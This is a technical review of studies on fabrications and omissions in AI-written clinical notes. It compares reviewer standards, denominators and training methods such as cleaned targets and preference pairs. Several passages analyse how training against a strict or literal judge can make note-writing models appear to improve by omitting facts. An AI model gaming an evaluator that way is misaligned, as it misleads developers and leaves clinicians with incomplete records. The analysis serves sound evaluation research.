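Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. Some of that range comes from differences in model quality, but reviewers also disagree about how serious a flaw must be to count as an error, and studies use different denominators. If a developer compares one study's rate before training with another study's rate after training, the difference may mostly reflect the reviewers' standards.

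### A census of three commercial scribes

The best evidence comes from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion to their work on judges that miss omissions. The team ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which are products that draft a note from a consultation, and collected 565 notes, most of them in August 2026. Of the consultations, 57 were British recordings with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and 40 were scripts the team wrote. Scribes B and C listened to replayed audio, while Scribe A received the transcript and wrote two notes per consultation in different formats. None of the scribes had access to a patient record.

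Models did the counting:

1. Claude Opus 5 checked every note against its transcript twelve times. Eleven passes each looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated how important each candidate was, and the 5,898 it rated high or medium went on to verification.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, models from different developers, separately tried to refute each candidate after reading the full note and transcript. Their instruction was to reject a candidate if rejecting it was "at all defensible", and also when in doubt. Both upheld 423 candidates and both rejected 4,663.
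4. GPT-5.4 decided the 812 cases on which they disagreed, and upheld 195.

That left 618 verified findings. At least one appears in 177 of the notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The share of notes is more reliable than the number of findings, because different passes often found the same error. When a model grouped findings that a single correction would fix, about 265 distinct errors remained.

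Many of the errors are serious. The largest group, 111 findings, concerns allergies and medicines. In one note, the scribe replaced the patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In another 93 findings, the scribe invented the patient's name or sex. It called one patient whose name was inaudible "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand. A scribe connected to a patient record would probably avoid most of these identity errors. Without them and a group of invented dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

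The share of notes with an error also depended on the consultations used. With the same products and counting procedure, it was 43.4% for the British consultations, 28.3% for the American ones and 17% for the team's own scripts.

Two clinicians then checked samples without knowing which candidates the models had upheld. A physician co-author agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings, and a clinician with no other role in the study agreed with all 12 they checked. The clinicians also judged as real errors all 13 sampled candidates that the models had rated important but rejected. These results suggest that few of the upheld findings are likely to be false and that the models probably rejected many real errors. However, the clinicians rejected only one of the 46 items, and the samples contained no planted false errors, so they may simply have been inclined to accept whatever they were shown.

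### The same notes under different instructions

Fox and colleagues also measured how much the review instruction affects the error count. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had the same model, Claude Opus 5, review every candidate again with the same evidence and settings but a more lenient instruction. Under the original strict instruction, the model had to reject any candidate that was a paraphrase, a normal documentation convention, a justified clinical inference or clinically immaterial. Under the lenient one, it had to decide whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

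The share of candidates upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. In all, 902 candidates changed from rejected to upheld, and none changed the other way. Because the census had stored each model's separate verdicts, it was possible to compare four standards on the same notes:

| Reviewer | Candidates upheld | Notes with an upheld error | Omissions among upheld errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
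| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

A developer might have GPT-5.5 review notes before training and Claude Opus 5 review them afterwards, both with the strict instruction. The reported share of notes with an error would then fall by about half, from 54.8% to 27.8%, even if training changed nothing. Using a panel of models doesn't solve this, because the full panel's count is almost the same as its harsher member's.

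None of the four rows gives the true error rate. The strict panel rejected candidates that both clinicians called real errors, while the lenient reviewer may have upheld many trivial ones. There was no independent answer key to check either reviewer's decisions against.

Multiplying a strict count by a fixed factor does not give the lenient count, because the instruction affects some errors far more than others. The strict panel upheld 4.3% of the candidate errors about text under the wrong heading, and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. Products also differed less under the lenient reviewer, where the share of candidates upheld was 1.2 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best, compared with 4.5 times under the strict panel.

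### Why omissions are a quarter of the errors in one audit and most of them in others

Omissions make up 23.1% of the census's findings, a much smaller share than in earlier audits. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial products, and omissions were 54% of the errors for one and 83% for the other. The share was 76.3% in an audit of five platforms by Anderson and colleagues (2025), and 86.3% when Kernberg and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT-4 write notes from transcripts.

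The census included a targeted pass for omissions, which produced 1,284 of the candidates that went to verification, more than any other targeted pass. The panel upheld only 6.1% of these, compared with 24.6% of the candidates for fabricated content. If it had upheld both at 24.6%, omissions would have been the largest class.

Omissions are matters of judgement, so a reviewer told to reject any reported error that is defensible can nearly always justify leaving a fact out. GPT-5.5 classified 40 of the rejected omissions and judged 26 to be immaterial or not required in that kind of note. In another 10, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, and the panel accepted that as enough.

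The earlier audits used human reviewers and different methods of finding errors. Kernberg and colleagues, for example, had experts score each note against a list of elements it should report. Differences between products also explain part of the spread, since the two that Biro and colleagues tested differed by 29 percentage points under the same reviewers.

In one earlier study, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians reviewed 356 drafts of their own notes and found accidental omissions in 18%. The census found omissions in 15.4% of notes. The similarity could easily be luck because the reviewers were so different.

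A strict reviewer that dismisses most candidate omissions can hide the harm of training a model to say less. Suppose a retrained model's notes contain 100 fewer candidate fabrications and 200 more candidate omissions. At its rates, the strict panel would count about 25 fewer fabrications and 12 more omissions, and the training would look like an improvement. The lenient reviewer upheld between 63% and 94% of candidates in every category with at least 20 cases. It would count at most 94 fewer fabrications and at least 126 more omissions, so the same training would look harmful.

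### Errors per sentence and errors per note

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report the lowest rate in the published range, 1.47%, in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. All of them worked for Tortus AI, which develops software that writes clinical notes. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, mostly varying the prompt or the steps GPT-4 followed to write a note. At least two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

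The doctors counted unsupported sentences in the note as hallucinations, and clinically relevant transcript sentences missing from the note as omissions. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The team then rated the risk of major errors by combining their likelihood with the severity of the possible harm, a method borrowed from medical device certification.

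| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, although the omission percentage is only a little over twice the hallucination percentage. This is because omissions are counted as a share of transcript sentences and hallucinations as a share of note sentences, and the transcripts have almost four times as many sentences as the notes. In these data a hallucination is more likely than an omission to be major, as Asgari and colleagues emphasise, but major omissions still outnumber major hallucinations by more than three to one.

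The 3.45% omission rate is also a poor measure of coverage. Its denominator includes greetings, small talk and repeated questions that no note should contain, so even an empty note would score well below 100%.

Comparisons between the experiments are more useful than the pooled rates, since the counting procedure was the same throughout. In one experiment, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note. Compared with a structured prompt, this raised hallucinations from 9 to 54 and omissions from 138 to 235. Revising the structured prompt reduced major hallucinations from 4 to 1 and omissions from 138 to 84. The revised prompt asked for more detail and for all important negative findings, such as the absence of fever. Fabrications and omissions therefore fell together, though the evidence is modest because each experiment had only 25 notes and several parts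 of the prompt changed at once.

Hallucination rates are much higher when counted by note. The 191 hallucinated sentences could have affected at most 42% of the 450 notes, and the real share must be lower because 54 of those sentences came from 25 notes in one experiment. By coincidence, 42% is also the share of GPT-4 summaries with a hallucination in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025). A rate of 1.47% per sentence and 42% per note can therefore describe fairly similar notes.

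Williams and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo summarise 100 emergency visits. The source was the doctor's own note, which is shorter and tidier than a transcript. Both models date from 2023, so the results are a record of older technology:

| Summaries with at least one | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction of the source | 36% | 10% |
| Hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| Omission | 50% | 47% |

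GPT-4 did better on all three measures even though its summaries were shorter, with a median of 235 words against 370. Only 33% of its summaries had no errors.

That 33% depends on some debatable decisions about what counts as an error. The most common hallucination, with 15 cases, was GPT-4 filling in words that the hospital had removed to protect patients' privacy, which would not happen with an intact record. These errors could still be dangerous. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that a patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. Other hallucinations were follow-up instructions or warnings about when to return to hospital that were not in the doctor's note but were often appropriate for the patient. Excluding these kinds of error raised the error-free share to 47%.

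### Whether a reasonable inference is a fabrication

Evaluators disagree about whether a clinical note may include reasonable inferences, such as advice that suits the patient but appears nowhere in the source. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), who work for the clinical documentation company Augnito, argue that notes should contain reasonable medical inferences and that evaluators are wrong to count them as hallucinations. They had a language model write SOAP notes from 100 consultations, with sections for what the patient reports, what the doctor finds, the assessment and the plan. A literal judge, which accepted only explicit statements, gave a mean hallucination rate of 35.2%. An inference-aware judge gave 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%.

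In their main example, a man has had burning stomach pain for three weeks and has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months. The doctor orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers, and starts a drug to protect the stomach, but never names a diagnosis. The generated note lists peptic ulcer disease and acid reflux. The literal judge rejected both diagnoses and the inference-aware judge accepted them.

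There is a good case for accepting some inference. Doctors expect a note to explain why they ordered a test, and a model trained against a literal judge would learn to leave the explanation out. But a later reader will assume the doctor made the diagnosis, and nothing in the note shows that software supplied it. Fox and colleagues point out that Australia's medical regulator treats a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis the clinician did not state. The note also overstates certainty. Its assessment is "Peptic ulcer disease" without qualification, whereas the conversation supports "possible ulcer, awaiting tests".

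Inference accounts for only part of the drop from 35.2% to 9.1%. The literal judge rejected "emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and lisinopril because he had used the brand name, Zestril. The inference-aware judge also accepted synonyms, searched all sections for supporting facts and consulted medical databases. Vachhani and colleagues do not report how much each change contributed. They also compare only the average rates of the judge and the human annotators, which could match even if the two flagged different claims.

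The published example suggests that the inference-aware judge can be too generous. It accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs. The note also gives the man's age as 54 and his smoking history as 15 pack-years, the equivalent of a pack a day for 15 years. The transcript includes only that he smoked for about 15 years, not his age or how much he smoked. The published comparison shows no verdict on either claim. It does show both judges rejecting a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither appears in the published note.

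The choice of judge could reverse the result of a training experiment. Suppose a model's notes contain 100 claims, of which the literal judge flags 35 and the inference-aware judge flags 9 of the same 35. If training against the literal judge teaches the model to drop only the other 26, 74 claims remain. The hallucination rate then falls from 35% to 12% under the literal judge but rises from 9% to 12% under the inference-aware judge. The notes still contain the 9 claims that both judges flag, and they have lost 26 that a doctor might have wanted.

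## Training on generated or cleaned notes

SFT trains a model to reproduce its targets, including their faults. The model learns to fabricate if the targets state facts that the source lacks, and to omit if they leave out facts that the source contains. Notes written by doctors and by models often have both faults. Cleaning the targets by cutting unsupported text may reduce fabrications but increase omissions.

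### Why doctors' notes can teach fabrication

The doctor who wrote a target usually knew more than the training source contains. Adams (2024), in *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, gives several reasons for this in summaries of hospital stays. The exported records may be incomplete, an event may have occurred on the day of discharge, staff may never have documented it, or it may appear only in a table of results. The same happens in consultations, where a doctor who has read the patient's record can put an old diagnosis in the note without saying it aloud. In *FactsR* (2025), a study of a system that writes consultation notes, support fell slightly, to 0.914, in the step that added clinicians' own knowledge.

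In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (Adams, Shing and colleagues, 2022), only 60% of the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests in the targets appeared in the source. The targets were the sections of discharge summaries that recount the hospital stay, and the source was every note staff had written before discharge. Both came from MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital. In one case the target reports the removal of a chest tube "without complications", while the source records only the removal.

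SFT still raises the probability of "without complications" for that source. Since nothing in the source shows whether there were complications, the model can learn only how often doctors add the phrase. If they add it for 60% of such patients, the model will tend to add it about 60% of the time, whether or not the removal went smoothly. More examples make this estimate more accurate but don't supply the missing fact. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports 57 hallucinations in a model's summaries after SFT on clinicians' text, compared with 29 before.

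Doctors' summaries also omit information. Adams cites earlier findings that 33–63% of discharge summaries lacked diagnostic test results and 2–40% lacked the medicines the patient went home with. A model that imitated such summaries perfectly would omit this information too.

### Deleting unsupported text or replacing it

Deleting unsupported claims shortens the target notes, so the model learns to write shorter notes. The model may also learn to avoid a topic. If doctors' notes often include doses that are missing from the supplied source, few doses remain after cleaning, and the model may stop mentioning doses even when the source has them. Replacing each unsupported claim with a supported one from the same source keeps the number of claims the same and gives the model more examples of stating facts found in the source.

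Adams and colleagues compared rewriting unsupported sentences with several ways of discarding data. To build training data for the rewriting model, they took 417,000 target sentences that had passed a test for support and had one model corrupt each sentence, partly by swapping in medical terms from similar sentences. They then trained a second model to restore the original from the corrupted version and up to five related source sentences. This second model rewrote the 595,000 target sentences that had failed the test.

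The table shows what summarisers wrote after training on each version of the data. Coverage here is the share of supported medical terms in the doctor's summary that also appear in the model's summary.

| Change to the training data | Unsupported terms in output | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 48.2% |
| Drop examples with much unsupported content | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Drop examples whose source has no admission note | 20.1% | 41.2% |
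| Keep all text, but skip unsupported terms in the loss | 33.8% | 47.7% |
| Replace unsupported sentences with the closest source sentence | 5.4% | 52.4% |
| Rewrite unsupported sentences | 5.6% | 57.1% |

Dropping examples halved the share of unsupported terms but lowered coverage. Rewriting examples instead cut fabrication much further and raised coverage by nine points. Adams and colleagues dropped whole examples and didn't try cutting only the unsupported sentences, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shorter targets.

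The scoring also somewhat favours rewriting, because the term-matching procedure used to score the results had helped to pick the sentences to rewrite. However, the improvement also appeared when a model that played no part in the rewriting checked the output: 76% of sentences were judged supported, up from 48% with the original data. A clinician who read ten cases rated the summaries from rewritten data higher for consistency with the source (3.5 out of 5 against 1.5) and relevance (3.0 against 2.2), but lower for coherence (2.7 against 3.5).

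Replacing a sentence can introduce new errors. In an example that Adams and colleagues use to illustrate their method, the doctor's sentence mentions two cough medicines that are missing from the source. The rewritten sentence omits them and says that the patient arrived on the ward with a cough and on BiPAP, a form of breathing support. The source mentions both the cough and BiPAP, but it appears to record that emergency staff had taken her off BiPAP before the transfer. If so, the new target contradicts the source, and a comparison of terms cannot detect the error because "BiPAP" appears in both.

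Clinicians' corrections of machine drafts also provide cleaned targets, and training on them can make notes shorter. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) describes a small model trained to turn drafts of the patient's history into the versions clinicians had filed. Its output was 17% shorter than the drafts. Much of the removed text was repetitive or had little to do with the main complaint, but the model also removed some pertinent negatives, such as "no chest pain" in a patient with breathlessness.

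A developer can guard against this when generating the corrections. In *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a paper on learning from clinicians' edits, a model simulates a clinician's edit of a drafted hospital summary. Its instructions are to add clinical details found only in the clinician's own summary and to keep the length about the same. This protects coverage, but it can bring the original mismatch back, because many details in clinicians' summaries have no support in the source. (FLAME, a method for training models to answer factual questions, instead uses the model's own answers as targets.)

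### A hundred cleaned summaries

In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) cleaned training targets by hand, then counted both fabrications and omissions. The models are now old, but few clinical studies of cleaned data have measured both. The task was to turn the hospital's technical account of a stay into a short letter for the patient. That account was the only source, although the doctors who wrote the real letters had the whole record.

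Two sixth-year medical students, both authors of the study, labelled 100 of the doctors' letters. Their protocol had eleven labels:

- nine for unsupported facts, divided by content (condition, procedure, medication, time, location, number, name, word, other);
- one for facts that contradict the source;
- one for facts that contradict general medical knowledge.

Two annotators checked 100 letters written by doctors for hallucinations. They marked the shortest span that would need changing and didn't count general advice, such as taking medicines as prescribed. After practising on twelve letters, they worked separately and then settled their differences. They ended up with 286 hallucinations, or 2.86 per letter, but had both independently found only about 1.55 per letter. Hegselmann and colleagues stress that most of the hallucinations aren't mistakes by the doctors, because the facts may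 well be true and recorded elsewhere.

The team then replaced each hallucination with a useful fact from the source, or removed it if no such fact fitted. They fine-tuned one copy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the 100 original letters and another on the 100 cleaned ones. Both copies wrote letters for the same 20 new patients, and the students labelled the letters without knowing which model had written each one.

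To measure omissions, each student marked the source information that seemed important for the patient, then marked where each letter mentioned it. Anything marked in the source but absent from the letter counted as a missing key fact. The students had no written protocol for this and did not reconcile their lists, so the reported figures are averages of two separate judgements.

| Per letter | Hallucinations | Missing key facts | Words |
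|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original letters | 2.60 | 3.77 | 98 |
| Llama 2, cleaned letters | 1.55 | 3.73 | 96 |
| GPT-4, five original letters in the prompt | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151 |
| GPT-4, five cleaned letters in the prompt | 0.40 | 0.97 | 159 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165 |

For Llama 2, hallucinations fell by 40% while the number of missing key facts and the length hardly changed, so the model apparently did not improve by writing less. The types of error fit the idea that cleaning the training data stops the model from learning to add unsupported facts. Across the 20 letters, unsupported conditions fell from 16 to 7 and unsupported medications from 9 to 1, while contradictions, which come from misreading a source that contains the answer, rose from 3 to 4.

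Twenty letters per model is a small sample, however. Treating the two sets as independent and using the published standard deviations, rough 95% intervals for the change per letter run from 0.9 fewer to 0.8 more missing facts and from 2.5 fewer to 0.4 more hallucinations. Comparing the models patient by patient could narrow both intervals, but the data are consistent with a real loss of coverage. The experiment also had no untuned Llama 2, so it doesn't show how fine-tuning itself affected coverage. GPT-4 without examples left out far fewer key facts than either copy of Llama 2 and also fabricated less.

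Labelling the doctors' letters took each student 36 hours, including the time spent settling differences. Hegselmann and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could find the same hallucinations. With the best prompt, only 20% of the passages it flagged matched ones the students had marked, and it found 21% of the students' passages. Deleting everything it flagged would mostly have removed text the students accepted, and would have left most of the hallucinations in place. Current models should be better, but any automatic cleaning carries the same risk, because each false alarm removes a supported fact from the targets.

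### Training on lists of names

A developer can avoid the mismatch by training on an invented task with a known answer. In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023) gave two models, Orca and Vicuna (13 billion parameters each), a list of random names and asked for, say, the first five whose first name begins with E. Any name in the answer that isn't on the list is a fabrication, which a simple program can detect. The models got the exact answer less than 1% of the time, and fewer than 17% of their answers contained only names from the list.

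Their method, SynTra, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It adds a series of trainable vectors to the end of the system message, the standing instruction that precedes every request, and adjusts them by gradient descent. The aim is to learn something like a general instruction to stay with the source. Training minimises

$$\alpha\,\ell_{\text{names}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{ref}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{names}}$ is the loss on the name lists. The second term, $\ell_{\text{ref}}$, measures how far the model's outputs move from the original model's on 50,000 ordinary reading-comprehension prompts. In the mixed setting $\alpha$ is 0.5. For comparison, Jones and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights, and they ran both methods on the name lists alone.

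They then tested the models on search questions, meeting summaries and 207 consultations from ACI-Bench, with GPT-4 judging whether each output contained anything unsupported. Training Orca's system message on the mixed data lowered the average share of outputs containing a fabrication from 25.8% to 18.3%, but fine-tuning all of Orca's weights on the same data raised it to 31.5%. For Vicuna, full fine-tuning on the name lists alone raised the rate from 35.9% to 58.2%, while full fine-tuning on the mixed data lowered it slightly, to 33.7%.

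Full fine-tuning worked better on the name lists, so the problem was the transfer to other tasks. Jones and colleagues suggest that the models picked up accidental features of the lists. For example, correct answers there never contain a line break, and a model that learns to avoid them may write "The items are:" and stop.

Jones and colleagues also checked whether the models were simply giving fewer details. In the consultation notes, they counted the medical terms that appear in the transcript and those that don't:

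| Model and training | Notes with a fabrication | Unsupported terms per note | Supported terms per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca, original | 47.0% | 9.9 | 17.2 |
| Orca, system message, mixed data | 28.6% | 8.0 | 16.9 |
| Orca, all weights, mixed data | 47.0% | 6.3 | 15.1 |
| Orca, all weights, names only | 45.4% | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| Vicuna, original | 50.2% | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| Vicuna, system message, mixed data | 42.3% | 6.3 | 15.0 |
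| Vicuna, all weights, mixed data | 50.5% | 5.3 | 14.5 |
| Vicuna, all weights, names only | 66.3% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Training the system message on mixed data removed 19.2% of Orca's unsupported terms and only 1.4% of its supported ones. For Vicuna, it removed 32.3% of unsupported terms and 14.8% of supported ones, so part of the improvement came from generating less content. Training only the system message can still increase fabrication. On the name lists alone, it raised the share of Vicuna's notes with a fabrication to 83.1%.

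Full fine-tuning on names alone cut Vicuna's unsupported terms by 85%, the largest drop in the table, because its notes had almost no medical content left. Orca lost two thirds of its supported terms, but the supported share of its terms rose from 63% to 74%, above the 68% it reached with the system message.

The number of supported terms only roughly measures coverage, because nobody listed what each note should contain. "Takes ibuprofen" counts as supported even if the patient has stopped. The software that finds the terms also makes mistakes, such as finding "rib" in "prescribe". But these problems can't explain a fall as large as the one from 17.6 terms to 0.2.

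### What generated notes lose before any training

Notes that a model writes for training data can themselves have gaps, and researchers can measure those gaps without training a note-writing model. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rephrase 4.6 million hospital notes. The models only had to restate existing text, which should be easier than summarising a conversation.

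To see what the rephrased notes had lost, Liu and colleagues compared classifiers trained on them with classifiers trained and tested on the originals. Both groups predicted death in hospital, readmission and billing group about equally well. The classifiers trained on rephrased notes were worse at predicting ICD codes, the detailed codes that hospitals assign to diagnoses. Their micro F1, which combines precision and recall over all 8,000 or so codes, was 4–10% lower. Most of this gap closed when the models rephrased the notes in chunks of about 150 words.

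A direct check of facts in a small sample, with Gemini 2.5 as judge, shows the price of chunking:

| Rephrasing of long notes | Facts per note | Supported by the original | Original facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, whole note | 101 | 90.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1, in chunks | 297 | 86.8% | 79.4% |
| Mistral, whole note | 186 | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Mistral, in chunks | 251 | 93.8% | 77.9% |

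Llama's precision fell by less than four points, but the chunked notes contain three times as many facts, so unsupported facts rose from roughly 10 to 39 per note. Supported facts rose from about 91 to 258. Liu and colleagues attribute many of the new errors to missing context. For example, a model that sees only one chunk may fill in a plausible detail when the correct one is in another chunk.

Rewriting can shorten a text while adding details that were not in it. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), models rewrote patients' accounts of their illness in clinical language. Accounts in two styles, averaging 261 and 301 words, shrank to averages of 174 and 167. About a third of these rewrites gave an age that the patient had not mentioned, typically eight years off the true one, and many added a vital sign, test result or dose. The models seem to have filled in what a clinical case usually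 contains. A developer who checked only the length of the rewrites would miss these additions.

One can also reject generated notes that leave too much out. Fatehi, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR*, built such a filter, called MedNotes. GPT-4.1 writes a note from a patient's coded records (diagnoses, medicines, procedures, test results), and other model calls evaluate it. MedNotes accepts the note only if it meets four conditions:

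1. Factual accuracy is at least 0.95.
2. The note covers at least 90% of the clinically significant items in the record.
3. A score for consistency between sections is at least 0.67.
4. The note contains no critical hallucination.

If a draft fails, the generator receives a list of its faults and the passages to keep, then tries again, for up to three rounds in all. The passages to keep matter because a model told only which text is unsupported can fix the problem by deleting content. Of 1,485 encounters, 69.4% passed in the first round and 91.4% by the third. MedNotes discarded the other 128.

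Over all final drafts, completeness averaged 99.1%, with 0.028 critical hallucinations per encounter, or about 42 in total. All of these must be in the 128 discarded drafts, since an accepted note cannot contain any. High completeness is much easier to reach here than with a conversation, because the source is a list of coded items and the prompt tells the generator to include all of those from the current encounter. Only 16 of the 454 first-round failures were for completeness alone. The evaluator that scores completeness also decides which drafts pass, and no held-out checker confirmed its scores.

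Both groups trained models on their generated notes to predict codes or section labels, not to write notes. Imperfect notes still helped with these tasks. When Liu and colleagues added rephrased notes to the originals, micro F1 for rare ICD codes rose from 0.04 to 0.10. Fatehi and colleagues raised micro F1 for procedure codes from 0.048 to 0.098 by adding their generated notes to 100 real ones.

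These gains don't carry over to note writing. A code classifier takes the note as input and learns to predict codes that come from the patient's record, so a detail missing from one note has little effect on what it learns. A note-writing model is trained to produce the note itself. If a rephrased note keeps 31% of the facts in the original, and a developer uses the original as the input and the rephrased note as the target for SFT, the model is trained to leave out the other 69%. Using the rephrased note as the input and a new summary of it as the target would avoid this, because the lost facts would be missing from the input too.

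## Training on pairs of faulty and corrected summaries

SFT gives a model examples to imitate but no examples to avoid. A preference pair supplies both. The DPO loss given earlier has the form $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, where the margin $m$ is the difference in square brackets: how much more the model in training favours the better text $y_w$ over the worse text $y_l$ than the frozen copy does. Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

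$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\big]$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the better text and lowers that of the worse one. The factor in front shrinks as $m$ grows, so a pair the model has already learned has little further effect. Where the two texts agree, their gradients largely cancel, so the model learns from whatever differs. For example, if a developer corrects a note by deleting a false diagnosis, the pair rewards leaving out diagnoses in general, not just false ones.

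### Deletion and replacement

Deleting errors is the easiest way to correct a summary. If a developer makes every correction this way, the better text is always the one with fewer claims. A small model of DPO shows the consequence. Suppose training can change only two things, the writer's general readiness to state a claim ($a$) and its extra readiness to state an unsupported one ($b$). For a note with $N$ claims, of which $U$ are unsupported,

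$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} = aN + bU + \text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for both notes in a pair, so it cancels in the margin. Both $a$ and $b$ start at zero.

The writer begins like the base model in the earlier example, stating each of 20 relevant facts with probability 75% and each of six tempting but unsupported claims with probability 50%. On average, it makes 15 supported claims and 3 fabrications. In a deletion pair, the worse note has all 18 claims and the better note has only the 15 supported ones. The margin is $-3a-3b$, so training lowers $a$ and $b$ equally. In a replacement pair, the developer replaces the three fabrications with three more facts from the source. Both notes then have 18 claims, so the margin is $-3b$ and training does not change $a$.

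Suppose training continues until the margin reaches $6\ln 2$, or about 4.2. The odds of stating an unsupported claim then fall to a quarter of their original value with either deletion or replacement pairs. Deletion pairs also halve the odds of stating any supported claim, while replacement pairs leave those odds unchanged.

| Training pairs | Supported claims | Fabrications | Support rate | Coverage |
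|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 3 | 83% | 75% |
| Deletion | 12 | 1.2 | 91% | 60% |
| Replacement | 15 | 1.2 | 93% | 75% |

Deletion pairs and replacement pairs both cut fabrications by 60%, but deletion pairs also removed three supported claims per note. The equal split between $a$ and $b$ is an assumption. A model that easily recognises unsupported claims could learn mostly through $b$ and lose little coverage. A model that can barely recognise them would learn mostly to write less, since that satisfies deletion pairs even if the model never checks the source, though it doesn't help satisfy replacement pairs.

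### Damaging a good summary

One way to control how the summaries in a pair differ is to start from a good summary and have a model make it worse. Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *SYNFAC-EDIT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do this to discharge instructions written by clinicians. Their prompt required equal numbers of additions and omissions and allowed at most five extra words, so that the better text would not simply be the shorter one.

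Their definition of a hallucination was unusual, however. An "add" edit inserts a detail from the record that the summary doesn't need, and an "omit" edit removes one that matters for diagnosis or treatment. In one example, GPT-4 removed shortness of breath and palpitations from a list of symptoms for which the patient should seek help, and inserted mentions of her anaemia and possible liver damage from a drug. The edited text has worse coverage and more clutter, but the record supports both additions. Pairs like this teach a model which facts belong in a summary, but very little about fabrication.

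Mishra and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the pairs. Two medical students compared 50 of its summaries with those of a model trained only with SFT, looking for both missing and incorrect information. When the training used GPT-4's edits, they preferred the DPO model's summary 60% of the time and the SALT model's summary 74% of the time. SALT, a method designed for small edits, lines up the two texts token by token. It then raises the probability of tokens that appear in both texts or only in the better one, and lowers the probability of tokens that appear only in the worse one. Because SALT directly reinforces the text that both versions share, it might protect coverage better than DPO, but the study doesn't measure coverage separately. Its main clinical score combines precision and recall of medical terms.

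Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, inserted actual fabrications into summaries of news articles. Their program finds names, dates and similar items in a good summary, and a language model replaces them with close but false values. A model then paraphrases one or more sentences with instructions that invite it to add details. Swapping a name leaves the number of claims unchanged, but a paraphrase with added details makes the worse text longer, so these pairs may partly reward brevity. (Developers of image-description models train on similar pairs.)

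The results show no clear loss of coverage. Lakara and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, and used GPT-4o to judge support and completeness. For completeness, scored from 1 to 5, they also gave GPT-4o a reference summary so it could check for missing facts.

| Parameters | Support rate: original / SFT / DPO | Completeness: original / SFT / DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 / 0.73 / 0.77 | 2.57 / 2.54 / 2.66 |
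| 1.5 billion | 0.81 / 0.84 / 0.86 | 3.22 / 3.15 / 3.20 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 / 0.93 / 0.93 | 3.30 / 3.52 / 3.43 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 / 0.96 / 0.96 | 3.30 / 3.79 / 3.80 |

DPO improved support more than SFT in the two smallest models, but had no advantage in models with 3 billion or more parameters. The completeness scores of DPO and SFT models differ by at most 0.12, which is within the spread that Lakara and colleagues report for the three smaller models. Because they found that shorter summaries tend to have higher support rates, they compare models by the average of support and completeness.

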